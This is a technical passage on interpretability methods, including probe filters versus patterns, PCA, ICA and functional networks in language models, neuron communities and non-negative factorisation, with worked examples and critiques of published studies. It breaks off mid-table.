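The probe that subtracts half of C from half of E gives C a large weight, even though C carries no information about negation. E also responds to questions, and subtracting C cancels that response. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave the target in place.

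A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from recordings. A pattern gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears in each recording channel, or in each unit of a network. A filter must pick up the signal and cancel everything else, so its weights depend on the noise. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) argues that the unwanted signals largely determine the direction of a linear model's weights.

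In one example from Haufe and colleagues, two conditions have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1, and both have a mean of 0 in channel 2. Within each condition, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, even though channel 2 alone can't distinguish the conditions. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone.

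For a single filter *b*, multiplying by the covariance matrix gives the pattern, up to a constant:

*a* ∝ S*b*.

If the conditions are equally common, the difference between their averages adds 1.5² to the variance of channel 1, which raises it to 3.27. The pattern for the weights (1, 2) is 2.67 in channel 1 (3.27 − 2 × 0.30) and 0 in channel 2 (−0.30 + 2 × 0.15), so it correctly shows the signal only in channel 1.

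Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a strong distractor overlapped with the signal. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression correlated with the true pattern at 0.44. Penalising the absolute or squared weights raised the correlation to 0.65 and 0.76, respectively. Converting the weights to patterns raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. Because the signal was known and data were plentiful, the simulation shows how misleading the weights can be even when the classifier has found the right signal.

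Trained networks show the same divergence. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added known features to images, such as a printed timestamp, and measured how the activations changed, which gave them a true direction for each feature. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, and on three datasets, patterns matched the true direction better than a classifier's weights did. The weights were better at separating images with the feature from images without it, which the classifier had learned to do. Rescaling the units brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the patterns still matched it better.

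The difference also matters for interventions. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), removing the pattern's direction from the activations prevents any linear probe from reading the attribute, while removing the filter's direction generally leaves some information that another linear probe can read.

A principal component's filter and pattern are the same up to a constant, because S*w* = λ*w*. *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* warns against confusing weights, which produce the scores, with loadings, which relate the scores back to the variables. In ordinary PCA the same numbers serve as both weights and loadings, but a probe's weights generally don't serve as loadings.

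An analyst could therefore compare the loadings with the attribute's pattern instead. For a least-squares probe, the pattern is *c*, the covariance of each unit with the attribute, so the comparison doesn't require a probe. In the six-unit network, these covariances are in the proportions 1, 1, 0, 0, 2 and 0, and their rank correlation with component 1 is 0.95.

But patterns have the opposite bias to probe weights. Their terms have sizes *r*ₖ√λₖ, so they favour components with large variance. Suppose an attribute has a correlation of 0.2 with a component of variance 100 and 0.8 with a component of variance 1. The terms are 2 and 0.8, so the pattern would again point to the wrong pathway.

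Correlating the scores directly with the attribute avoids both biases, because it measures *r*ₖ itself. Fiacco and colleagues did this for the class labels and for the disagreements between taggers. They also had each attribute's value for every input, so they could have done the same for antonyms or capital letters. Some attributes would still correlate with several pathways, a problem discussed in a later worked example.

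### Picking the best of many pathways

The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the sign of its ρ with a probe is too. A pathway with ρ = −0.30 is a better match than one with ρ = 0.20, because reversing its loadings changes its ρ to 0.30. Analysts should therefore compare absolute values. Fiacco and colleagues report only positive values, so they may have either taken absolute values or chosen the highest signed value. If they chose the highest signed value, some matches would depend on the signs that the software happened to produce.

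Choosing the best of many pathways also inflates the result. If loadings and weights are unrelated, ρ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(N − 1), where N is the number of units. For an imagined network with 500 units, this is 0.045. The highest of several such values, treated as independent, would on average be:

| Pathways compared | Expected highest ρ by chance |
|---|---|
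| 15 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.10 |
| 175 | 0.12 |

At that size, the attention model's 0.29 for numbers and 0.19 for antonyms would stand out, but its 0.08 for negation would not. The BiLSTM encoder's 0.10 for antonyms would be below the chance level for 175 pathways. Of the CNN tagger's 24 reported values, 11 would be below the chance level for 40 pathways.

Fiacco and colleagues do not report how many units they recorded, so these chance levels are only illustrative. They report a p-value below 0.001 for every rank correlation, including those of 0.04. In a standard two-sided test, a correlation of 0.04 would need about 6,800 units to reach that level, even before correcting for the choice of the best pathway. The test also treats units as independent, although units that vary together tend to have similar loadings.

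### 15 pathways against 175

Fiacco and colleagues conclude that the attention model has "significantly more internal coherence" because it needed 15 pathways, compared with 175 for the BiLSTM encoder. The counts alone can't establish this. If the two representations had the same number of units on comparable scales, a smaller count would mean that the units varied together more.

The number of components depends partly on the size of the representation. In a representation of 20 unrelated units with equal variances, each component explains 5% of the variance, so it takes 15 components to explain 75%. With 233 such units it takes 175, though neither representation has any coherence. The attention model surely had more than 20 units, but without the actual numbers a reader can't tell how much size contributed to the difference.

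Unequal scales can produce an even larger difference. Suppose a representation has 300 unrelated units, each with a standard deviation of 1. Explaining 75% of the variance takes 225 components. If the standard deviation of ten units rises to 10, those units account for 1,000 of the total variance of 1,290, or 78%, so ten components are enough even though the units are no more closely related than before. Fiacco and colleagues do not report standardising their activations, so differences in scale could have affected their counts.

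The designs of the two models make this a serious possibility. An LSTM's outputs always lie between −1 and 1, but the attention model sums its comparisons over all the words in a sentence, so its activations can grow with sentence length. If many units gain about 1 per word, they all rise from about 10 for a 10-word sentence to about 30 for a 30-word one, and one component can capture most of that change. In the attention model, pathway 0, which has the most variance, was the best match for the length-difference category, though its ρ was only 0.10.

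The networks also differed in accuracy, with F1 scores of 72.8 and 57.4, and Fiacco and colleagues did not tune either one for performance. Better training might have changed the BiLSTM encoder's count. A fairer comparison would standardise the units, train each design several times and report the number of units. It would also repeat the count after shuffling each column separately, which removes the relations between units but keeps their number and scale. The claim of greater coherence would have better support if shuffling increased the attention model's component count by a much larger factor than the BiLSTM encoder's.

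## Pathways as independent components

The scores of two principal components are uncorrelated, but one can still depend on the other. For this reason, Fiacco and colleagues replaced PCA with independent component analysis (ICA) in their 2023 study of networks that grade essays. Like PCA, ICA takes the activation matrix and gives each component a loading for every unit and a score for every input. But it chooses components whose scores are as independent as possible, rather than those with the largest variance.

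### Uncorrelated but dependent

Two variables are independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. In terms of probabilities, this means

p(*y*₁, *y*₂) = p(*y*₁) × p(*y*₂).

A correlation of zero is a weaker condition than independence, because it rules out only a straight-line relation. The earlier pair of units has activations *n* + *q* and *n* − *q*, where *n* marks a negation and *q* a question. On a plain statement, a question, a negated statement and a negated question, the first unit has the values 0, 1, 1, 2 and the second 0, −1, 1, 0. Their correlation is zero, but the second unit still depends on the first. When the first is 0 or 2, the second is 0, and when the first is 1, the second is 1 or −1.

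After centring, these are the same four points that Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) use in *Independent Component Analysis* to explain the difference. If the two variables were independent, the average of *y*₁²*y*₂² would equal the product of the averages of *y*₁² and *y*₂², which is ½ × ½ = ¼. Instead it is 0, because one of the two values is always zero.

PCA can't separate negations from questions here. The two units have equal variances and no correlation, so the variance is the same in every direction. The two units, the two features and any rotation in between are equally good PCA solutions.

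The problem is more general than ties between eigenvalues. Let T hold the scores of K components, each scaled to a variance of 1, and let R be any rotation, so that RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. The covariance matrix of the rotated scores TR is

RᵀIR = RᵀR = I.

The rotated scores are therefore also uncorrelated, with a variance of 1. For 66 components, a rotation has 66 × 65 / 2 = 2,145 free angles, and the covariances do not determine any of them. PCA chooses the directions of largest variance, which may not track attributes. ICA instead uses the shape of the scores' distribution to choose the rotation.

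### Centre, whiten and rotate

ICA begins by centring each column, as PCA does. It then whitens the data, which means replacing the units with uncorrelated variables that all have a variance of 1. One way to do this is to divide the scores of each principal component by their standard deviation:

*z* = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ*x*,

where *x* is a centred row, the columns of E are the eigenvectors and D holds the eigenvalues. Whitening puts a component that explains 0.1% of the variance on the same footing as one that explains 50%. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore suggest dropping the smallest components at this stage, which often reduces noise.

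The remaining step is to find the rotation. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables usually has a distribution closer to a Gaussian (the bell curve) than the variables themselves do. A score that mixes two independent features should therefore be more Gaussian than a score that follows only one, so ICA rotates the whitened data until the scores are as far from Gaussian as possible.

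One measure of distance from a Gaussian is kurtosis. For a score *y* with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, it is

kurt(*y*) = average of *y*⁴ − 3.

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 0. Distributions with a sharp peak and rare extreme values have positive kurtosis, and flat or two-valued distributions have negative kurtosis. For the two units above, rotating the whitened data gives:

| Rotation | Variance | Kurtosis | Correlation with negation | Correlation with question |
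|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (the first unit) | 1 | −1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 15° | 1 | −1.25 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 1 | −1.75 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 45° | 1 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The variance is the same at every angle, but kurtosis is furthest from zero at 45°, where the score varies only with negation. The score on the perpendicular component varies only with questions.

FastICA, a widely used algorithm, finds such directions without trying every angle. For kurtosis, it replaces the current direction *w* with

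*w*ₙₑw = average of *z*(*w*ᵀ*z*)³ − 3*w*,

and then rescales it to length 1. It repeats the step until the direction stops changing. Starting from 15° in the example, one step leads to 34° and the next to 44.6°, apart from a change of sign. When there are several components, the algorithm also keeps them at right angles to each other.

A few extreme values can dominate kurtosis. The coordinate from the earlier example, which is large only at the first token of each 128-token text, has a kurtosis of 123, compared with −2 for a feature present in half the inputs. FastICA therefore often uses the average of log cosh(*y*), which grows much more slowly than the *y*⁴ in kurtosis when *y* is large.

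Whether kurtosis can separate two features also depends on the mix of inputs. A feature that is present in about 21% of inputs and absent from the rest has a kurtosis of zero. Kurtosis could not separate two such features at any angle, though another measure might. Balancing the sample would make them easy to separate by kurtosis.

### What ICA leaves undetermined

Unlike PCA components, which are ordered by how much variance they explain, independent components are numbered arbitrarily, as *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) notes about its own ICA maps. The same pathway could have a low number in one run and a high number in the next.

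Each component's sign is arbitrary, as in PCA, and so is its scale. Doubling a component's scores and halving its loadings gives the same activations, so analysts usually fix the variance of the scores at 1.

Gaussian features are a more serious limitation. If two independent features are both Gaussian, every rotation of them is also a pair of independent Gaussians, so ICA cannot tell which rotation gives the original features. It can handle one Gaussian feature but not two. This could matter in a network because a sum of many small influences tends to be close to Gaussian.

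The analyst must also decide how many components to extract. Adding a component in ICA can change all the others, because it changes the space in which they are rotated, whereas in PCA the earlier components stay the same. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) notes that ICA components depend on the number extracted in its analysis of brain recordings.

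The filter for an independent component can differ from its pattern, as it can for a probe but not for a principal component. In the six-unit network, the pattern for negation covers only A, B and E, but the filter for negation also subtracts C. An analyst who used the filter to define the pathway would wrongly include C.

Even a well-defined rotation can be hard to compute. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran FastICA on a million token activations from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. FastICA converged for every component in only two layers. Scaling every activation vector to the same length, so that tokens with massive activations no longer had much longer vectors than the rest, raised this to eight layers. Also counting layers where at least 95% of the components converged raised it to ten. A starting token can still be an outlier after this rescaling, since its vector can point in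 a distinct direction.

Their results do support the general approach. In three language models, the components were much less Gaussian than random directions, and they predicted concepts from a small number of scores better than principal components did. This is evidence that the shape of a distribution can reveal useful directions that variance misses, but not that the components are independent. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that the procedure returns the least Gaussian directions it can find even if the data do not come from a mixture of independent sources.

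### Four essay graders

Fiacco and colleagues applied ICA to four Longformers, which are transformers designed for long texts. They trained each model to score essays from 0 to 4 on one quality: organisation, main idea, support (the use of evidence) or language. The training essays came from a pool of more than 50,000 written in response to 95 prompts. On prompts held out of training, the models' agreement with human graders ranged from 0.784 to 0.839, on a scale where 1 is perfect and large disagreements count more than small ones.

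Fiacco and colleagues compared the models in pairs, using only essays on prompts held out from both models' training. For each model, they counted how many principal components it took to explain 95% of the variance, then ran ICA with that many components. Units in different networks have no natural correspondence, but both models had component scores for the same essays, so they placed the two sets of scores side by side and applied ICA again. They call the results functional groups. A group could draw on components from one model or both.

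| Models compared | Essays | Components, first model | Components, second model | Functional groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation and main idea | 407 | 119 | 55 | 125 |
| Organisation and language | 275 | 96 | 66 | 110 |
| Organisation and support | 144 | 66 | 36 | 68 |
| Language and main idea | 341 | 78 | 55 | 93 |
| Language and support | 72 | 34 | 28 | 38 |
| Support and main idea | 260 | 45 | 49 | 64 |

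The organisation model yielded 66 components from 144 essays, 96 from 275 and 119 from 407. The network was the same each time, so the number of components depends partly on the sample. For the main idea model, the number seems to level off, with 49 components from 260 essays and 55 from both 341 and 407.

Comparisons within a row are more reliable because both models process the same essays. Organisation had more components in all three of its comparisons. All four models also have the same architecture, which removes one problem with the 2019 comparison of 15 and 175 pathways. Fiacco and colleagues infer that scoring organisation is more intricate. The counts show that the model's activations vary in more directions, but not that the model uses all of them to produce its score. Differences in the scale of the units could also affect the counts.

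Independent components normally all have the same variance, so if the organisation and main idea models had unrelated components, keeping 95% of the variance would mean keeping 166 of the 174 as functional groups. The actual number was 125, so the two models' scores must overlap. But with 174 components and only 407 essays, some overlap would arise by chance.

Small samples also make it easy for ICA to find directions that describe only one essay. After whitening 144 essays to 66 components, the average squared length of an essay's vector is 66, so at least one essay must lie √66, or about 8, standard deviations or more from the average in some direction. The kurtosis in that direction is at least 66²/144 − 3, or about 27, even if the activations are pure noise. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend reducing the number of dimensions partly to prevent this kind of overfitting, but the 95% rule left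 nearly half as many components as essays.

### Grouping the attributes too

Fiacco and colleagues recorded between 67 and 148 attributes for each comparison. Some were simple counts, such as the number of words and paragraphs. Others described how an essay's clauses relate to each other, for example by contrast or evidence, or how often the essay used words from various lists. The researchers also recorded the prompt, the genre and the demographics of the student's school.

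Many of these attributes are correlated. Long essays tend to have more paragraphs, so a component that correlates with length will probably also correlate with paragraph count. To deal with this, Fiacco and colleagues ran ICA separately on each type of attribute, keeping enough components for 99% of the variance. In the largest comparison, this reduced 148 attributes to 114 attribute groups.

These groups can be hard to describe. One increases with the number of sentences, average word length and variation in sentence length, but decreases with the number of words, the number of paragraphs and average sentence length. It correlated at 0.75 with a functional group, a much closer match than any in the 2019 study, but the analyst still has to work out what this combination of measurements means.

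A functional group counted as important if its scores had an absolute correlation above 0.2 with a model's predictions, its errors or the difference between the two models. The same threshold determined whether it aligned with an attribute group. In each comparison, between 13 and 29 functional groups were both important and aligned. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variance, and a later section includes a calculation of how easily such alignments arise by chance.

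Two of the three published examples correlate at only −0.13 with the predictions listed beside them, so if they qualified as important, they did so in some other way. In the third, the matching attribute group consists of the two models' errors and the difference between their scores. This links the functional group to how the models performed, but doesn't identify anything in the essays that the group might track.

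The types of attributes do fit what Fiacco and colleagues expected. This table gives the share of each model's aligned attribute groups that belonged to each type:

| Model | Word lists | Relations between clauses | Demographics and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 13% | 41% | 21% |
| Support | 19% | 36% | 13% |
| Language | 26% | 30% | 19% |
| Main idea | 21% | 23% | 23% |

Among the models, organisation had the largest share of alignments with clause relations, and language had the largest share with word lists. This is the best evidence in the study that the alignments reflect what the models learned, because random matches would be unlikely to give the expected model the highest share for both types. The percentages would be more informative if shown with the number of attribute groups of each type available to match.

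Demographic alignments were more worrying at first. Many functional groups correlated with attribute groups that included a school's ethnic composition or the share of its students in a subsidised lunch programme. Fiacco and colleagues attributed these correlations to essay topics, because some prompts came only from certain schools. Many of the same attribute groups also included prompts, and examining the essays supported this explanation.

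The design makes this explanation plausible. Each model's input was the essay, its genre and its grade range, with nothing about the school, so any link to demographics must have come through the text or those labels. But differences in writing style between schools would also come through the text. When a prompt comes from only one school, correlations can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the students. Separating them would require essays on the same prompt from several schools.

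### Independence given the input

Fiacco and colleagues also state a formal condition for their method. For any two functional components *f*ᵢ and *f*ₖ, they write

*f*ᵢ ⊥ *f*ₖ | X, Y,

which means that the two are independent once the inputs X and predictions Y are known.

Any two parts of an ordinary trained network are independent given the input, because the input fixes every activation and a constant is independent of everything. Units A and B of the six-unit network satisfy this condition even though they are identical on every sentence. If the input is known to be a negated statement, for example, both units are known to be 1, so learning the value of A adds no information about B. Principal components would also satisfy the condition, so it gives no reason to prefer ICA.

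What ICA tries to achieve is independence across the sample:

p(*f*ᵢ, *f*ₖ) = p(*f*ᵢ) × p(*f*ₖ), with the probabilities taken over essays.

This condition is much more demanding, and whether it holds depends on who wrote the essays. Students who organise their essays well may also use evidence well. If so, and a network had one part for each skill, the scores of the two parts would be dependent, and ICA could return mixtures of the parts rather than the parts themselves.

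Fiacco and colleagues also argue that if the network and the attributes share a hidden variable, some functional component will be roughly proportional to some attribute group. This requires that the shared variable be independent of the others in both analyses and that there be enough inputs to find it. The first requirement is not met, because some prompts were used only in certain schools, so topic and school were not independent in the sample.

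### Functional networks in language models

Neuroscientists have long used ICA to find networks of brain regions that are active together. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base. They recorded the output of the feed-forward block in every layer, which gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 units for GPT-2. These units are the numbers each block adds to the residual stream, not the neurons inside the block, so the earlier doubts about the meaning of stream coordinates apply.

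Each functional network consists of the units in which one component from independent component analysis appeared most strongly. The study used four kinds of text: news, Wikipedia articles, maths problems and computer code. Analysing 100 texts together gave ten networks, which served as templates. The study then analysed another 100 texts one at a time and counted how many of the resulting networks resembled a template.

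The measure of resemblance was Jaccard overlap, the number of units two networks share divided by the number in either. An overlap above 0.2 counted as a match. Two networks of 30 units each would match if they shared 11, since 11/49 is 0.22, even though 19 units in each would be different. Adding up the matches for all ten templates gives:

| Model | News | Wikipedia | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
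| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Random groups would almost never match, because two random sets of 30 units out of 9,216 share 0.1 units on average. GPT-2 therefore has groups of units that recur from text to text. In ChatGLM3, however, five of the ten templates had no matches with any kind of text.

But the GPT-2 matches may not represent ten distinct networks. One template had 208 matches among the 100 Wikipedia texts, so some texts must have contained several networks that matched it. The 100 code texts had 1,021 matches in total. At ten networks per text, they would produce only 1,000 networks, so some networks must have matched more than one template.

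A few high-variance units could produce this overlap. A component's strength in a unit is the covariance between the unit and the component's score, and it can't exceed the unit's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues do not report standardising the activations. Without that step, units with very large activations could pass the threshold in many components, and the recurring groups might consist mainly of these same units.

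Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to size. They suggest that larger models divide their functions into finer parts, so ten components from a short text can't match the detail of the templates. They expect longer texts and more components to produce more matches. If they are right, repeating the ChatGLM3 analysis with 64 or 128 components should recover the templates, but they do not report that comparison.

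Poor reproducibility would explain the results just as well. Ten components estimated from one short text may depend heavily on that text, and the problem could be worse in a model with 114,688 units. The three models also come from different developers and differ in much more than size. Extracting the templates twice, from separate sets of 100 texts, would help identify the cause. If the two sets of templates agreed for ChatGLM3, the short individual texts would probably be the problem. If they disagreed, there would be little reason to trust the templates.

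### Switching the networks off

Liu and colleagues also tested what happened when they switched off the units in the networks. This shows the accuracy of GPT-2, which they had trained further on each task:

| Task | Normal | 15% of units off at random | Ten networks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
| News topic (AG News) | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
| Question answering pairs (QNLI) | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.681 |
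| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 |

The ten networks contained less than 2% of GPT-2's units, but removing them did far more damage than removing 15% of the units at random, which shows that they included units important to GPT-2.

Most of the individual networks had little effect. On the news task, switching off one network of 15 units reduced accuracy from 0.861 to 0.675, but switching off another of the same size reduced it only to 0.848, and switching off the largest, with 72 units, reduced it to 0.847. The ten networks' sizes add up to 366 units, or 4% of the total. If these are the same ten that together make up less than 2%, at least half of that count must be repeats, which again suggests that the networks share units.

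Random units are also a weak comparison if the networks contain the units with the most extreme activations. Sun and colleagues showed that setting only four massive activations to zero could severely damage LLaMA2-7B. A better control would switch off the same number of high-variance units, chosen without ICA. If that did as much damage, the original result would be little evidence that the units in a network work together.

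In the larger models, switching off ten networks reduced accuracy on most tasks to zero or nearly zero. This is worse than random guessing, so the models had evidently stopped giving usable answers. ChatGLM3 often produced gibberish when asked for a summary with just one network switched off, yet almost none of its networks matched a template. A group can therefore contain essential units without recurring.

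Liu and colleagues then did the reverse, keeping only the units in the networks. GPT-2 matched its normal accuracy with 865 units (9% of the total) when judging whether two questions have the same meaning, and with 2,109 units (23%) when judging whether sentences are grammatical. On the grammar task, extracting 512 components instead of 256 produced fewer units and reduced accuracy from 0.778 to 0.609. Changing the number of components changed which units the method selected, instead of just adding more.

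### Units or tokens as samples

ICA needs a set of samples over which the components are independent. The samples were essays in the essay study and can be tokens in an analysis of language models. Independence over tokens means that knowing one component's score on a token gives no information about another's. The unit groups may still overlap in any way.

The alternative is to transpose the matrix and treat the units as samples. Researchers call this spatial ICA because in brain scans the samples are locations in the brain. It makes the groups independent across units, so knowing how strongly a unit belongs to one group gives no information about how strongly it belongs to another. The groups' scores may still be correlated across tokens.

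In the six-unit network, the choice can change the result. Negation and question are independent across the four sentences, so ICA with sentences as samples can return both features. Across units A to F, negation has strengths 1, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, and question has strengths 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Their correlation is 0.32, mainly because E belongs to both. Spatial ICA can't return both groups, because its groups must be uncorrelated across units.

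An analyst who wants each pathway to track a separate attribute should therefore usually treat inputs as samples. Spatial ICA may suit data with few inputs and many units. In *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) use a form of spatial ICA called CanICA to decide which units to delete from a model. They standardise each unit first. Because they analyse each layer separately, the networks they find cannot span layers, although they expect that such networks exist.

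Their procedure also allows for networks that change with the texts. They divide 3,200 texts into 80 groups of 40. For each layer, they extract 128 networks from each group and keep any unit that appears in an important position in at least one network. The method can work well even if no network appears twice, because it uses only the combined list of units.

With 20% of Vicuna-7B removed, the functional-network method gave a perplexity of 16.4 on Wikipedia text, compared with 16.7 for FLAP, which doesn't use functional networks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The original model scored 11.3. At 30%, FLAP did better, with 24.8 against 26.0. These figures leave out a correction that can be added to either method. The networks are therefore useful for pruning, but their advantage over FLAP's simpler measure of importance is small and inconsistent.

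The number of components mattered more. In a smaller test with 40 texts, perplexity was 22.3 with 10 components, 23.2 with 64, 18.5 with 256 and 20.2 with 512. Liu and colleagues suspect that the algorithm did not converge with 512 components.

### Matching networks between models

*FNF* (2026), by Liu, Ning and colleagues from the same research group, uses functional networks to detect whether one model is a modified copy of another. They give both models the same ten Wikipedia texts and extract 64 networks from each model with CanICA. They average the activations of each network's units at every token to track how the network's activity changes through the text. They calculate the rank correlation between the activity of every network in one model and every network in the other, and average it over the ten texts. The highest of the 4,096 (64 × 64) averages is the similarity score.

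| Models compared | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat | One trained further from the other | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | Shared origin | 0.83 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B | Shared origin | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family, different sizes | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | Different families | 0.38 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.30 |
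| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.21 |

Related models scored higher than unrelated ones, although the gap between 0.46 and 0.38 is narrow. Llemma's score is striking because it was trained on about 700 billion more tokens starting from LLaMA2. At least one pattern of activity survived that training, while separately trained models with the same architecture had no comparable match.

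The score depends on only the best of 4,096 pairs, so the other 63 networks in each model might have no counterpart. The best match might also reflect something simple, such as token position or punctuation. Because both models read the same ten texts, a high score does not show that either model's networks would reappear on different texts, as the ChatGLM3 templates failed to do.

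## Pathways from clusters and sparse features

Principal and independent component analysis give every unit a loading on each component, so a component has no definite members until the analyst picks a cut-off. Clustering sorts units or inputs into separate groups from the start. Sparse autoencoders produce graded scores, but only a few are above zero on any one input.

### Communities of correlated units

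One way to group units is to draw a graph that links units with correlated activations, then look for communities, which are sets of units with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) built one such graph, which they call a co-activation graph, for each of three image classifiers. They included the output classes as nodes, so a community could contain both hidden neurons and the classes associated with them.

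They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation because they did not expect the relations between neurons to be linear. In the two smaller classifiers, they then deleted every link below 0.3. They chose this threshold by trial and error, aiming to keep only significant positive correlations without breaking the graph into pieces.

In the six-unit network, D and F have no links because they never change. The remaining units have links of 1.00 between A and B, 0.89 between A and E, 0.89 between B and E, and 0.45 between C and E. A threshold of 0.3 keeps all four links, while 0.5 disconnects C.

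A common way to divide the graph is to maximise its modularity:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ),

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between units *i* and *j*, kᵢ is the total weight of unit *i*'s links and *m* is the total weight of all links. The last term is 1 if the two units are in the same community and 0 otherwise. Modularity is high when the links inside communities are stronger than the units' overall link weights would lead one to expect. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, search for the best division with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for large graphs.

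With the threshold at 0.3, modularity is 0 if A, B, C and E form one community and −0.01 if C is separated from the others. The best division therefore puts C with A and B, although its correlation with each of them is zero. With the threshold at 0.5, the community is A, B and E. Whether C, the unit that detects questions, belongs to the group that tracks negation thus depends on the threshold.

Modularity determines the number of groups without any extra setting, but under other rules the number depends on a resolution setting, γ. The constant Potts model, for example, adds up the link weights inside the groups and subtracts γ for every pair of units in the same group. Adding C to the group of A, B and E adds 0.45 and subtracts 3γ, so C joins only if γ is below 0.15. If γ is above 0.89, E is left out as well.

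Thresholds can also link unrelated neurons in large networks. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) links the 7.5% of neuron pairs with the highest cosine similarity to lay the neurons out on a map. This rule would create about 37,500 links among a thousand neurons even if they were unrelated. A fixed correlation threshold avoids that problem but needs enough inputs. Among 5,000 unrelated units recorded on 100 inputs, around 15,000 pairs would have a correlation above 0.3 by chance.

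Keeping only positive links also separates units that are exact opposites. PCA would put them in one component with opposite signs.

The graph also depends on which inputs are used. Gross and Spieker study networks that choose actions in simulated environments, and they build a separate graph for each label, such as states where the choice of action matters greatly. Comparing the graphs can show which links depend on the label, but a graph built within one label can leave out units whose values depend on that label. If the analyst used only the two negated sentences, A and B would be constant and lose all their links, leaving only the link between C and E, with a correlation of 1.

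Each unit belongs to exactly one community. PCA gave E loadings of 0.85 and 0.15 in the two components, but a hard division counts E fully towards negation and not at all towards questions. Hard groups are easy to list and switch off, but they suit polysemantic units poorly, and the analyst still has to turn each group into a score, for example by averaging its units.

Some evidence suggests that communities reflect what a network has learned. Horta and colleagues report that most of the classifiers' mistakes involved classes that share many neurons in the graph. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) found that modularity correlated with training accuracy, more strongly in later layers. This correlation is weaker evidence, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither depends on the other.

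### Linking neurons by their influence

Because B copies A, a graph of correlations always groups it with A, even though B has no effect on the output. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, avoid this by linking neurons that influence the same predictions. They gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B ten million prompts and scored each feed-forward neuron at the last token of each prompt:

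*a* = | *h* × ∂ log p(*ŷ*)/∂*h* |,

where *h* is the neuron's activation and *ŷ* is the model's most likely next token. The score estimates how much the log probability of that token would change if the neuron were zero. With the output in place of the log probability, B would score zero on every sentence.

For each prompt, the method keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each of 30 layers, then counts how often each pair appears together. Neurons that score highly on many prompts will often coincide by chance, so the link weight is a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds what the neurons' separate frequencies predict. If two neurons each appear on 1% of 10,000,000 prompts, they would appear together by chance on about 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 prompts.

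They required a z-score of at least 8, which in this example requires about 1,250 joint appearances. They divided the graph into communities at six values of γ and pooled the results, so a neuron can belong to several communities.

They then tested the communities on new prompts. In one test, they set a community's neurons to zero. In another, they kept those neurons and set the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers to zero, except for a few that score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.

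One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model favour words that start with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing these neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons barely changed most predictions. Keeping only the six neurons and four of the frequent ones, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. Random neurons are a weak baseline, but the last result does not depend on them.

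Communities of up to 128 neurons could replace the neurons in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and in at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The attention heads and the remaining layers kept working, so even in these cases the communities are partial explanations. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the other prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or communities that the method missed.

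### Parts that can only add

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) lies between hard groups and the signed loadings of PCA. It approximates the activation matrix, without centring it, as

X ≈ TW,

where T holds each input's scores on K parts and W holds each unit's loading in each part. No number in T or W can be negative, and the analyst chooses K in advance. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, each part can then only add to the activations. A unit can belong to several parts, and a loading of zero leaves it out of a part altogether.

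For the six-unit network and K = 2, NMF can reproduce the matrix exactly:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
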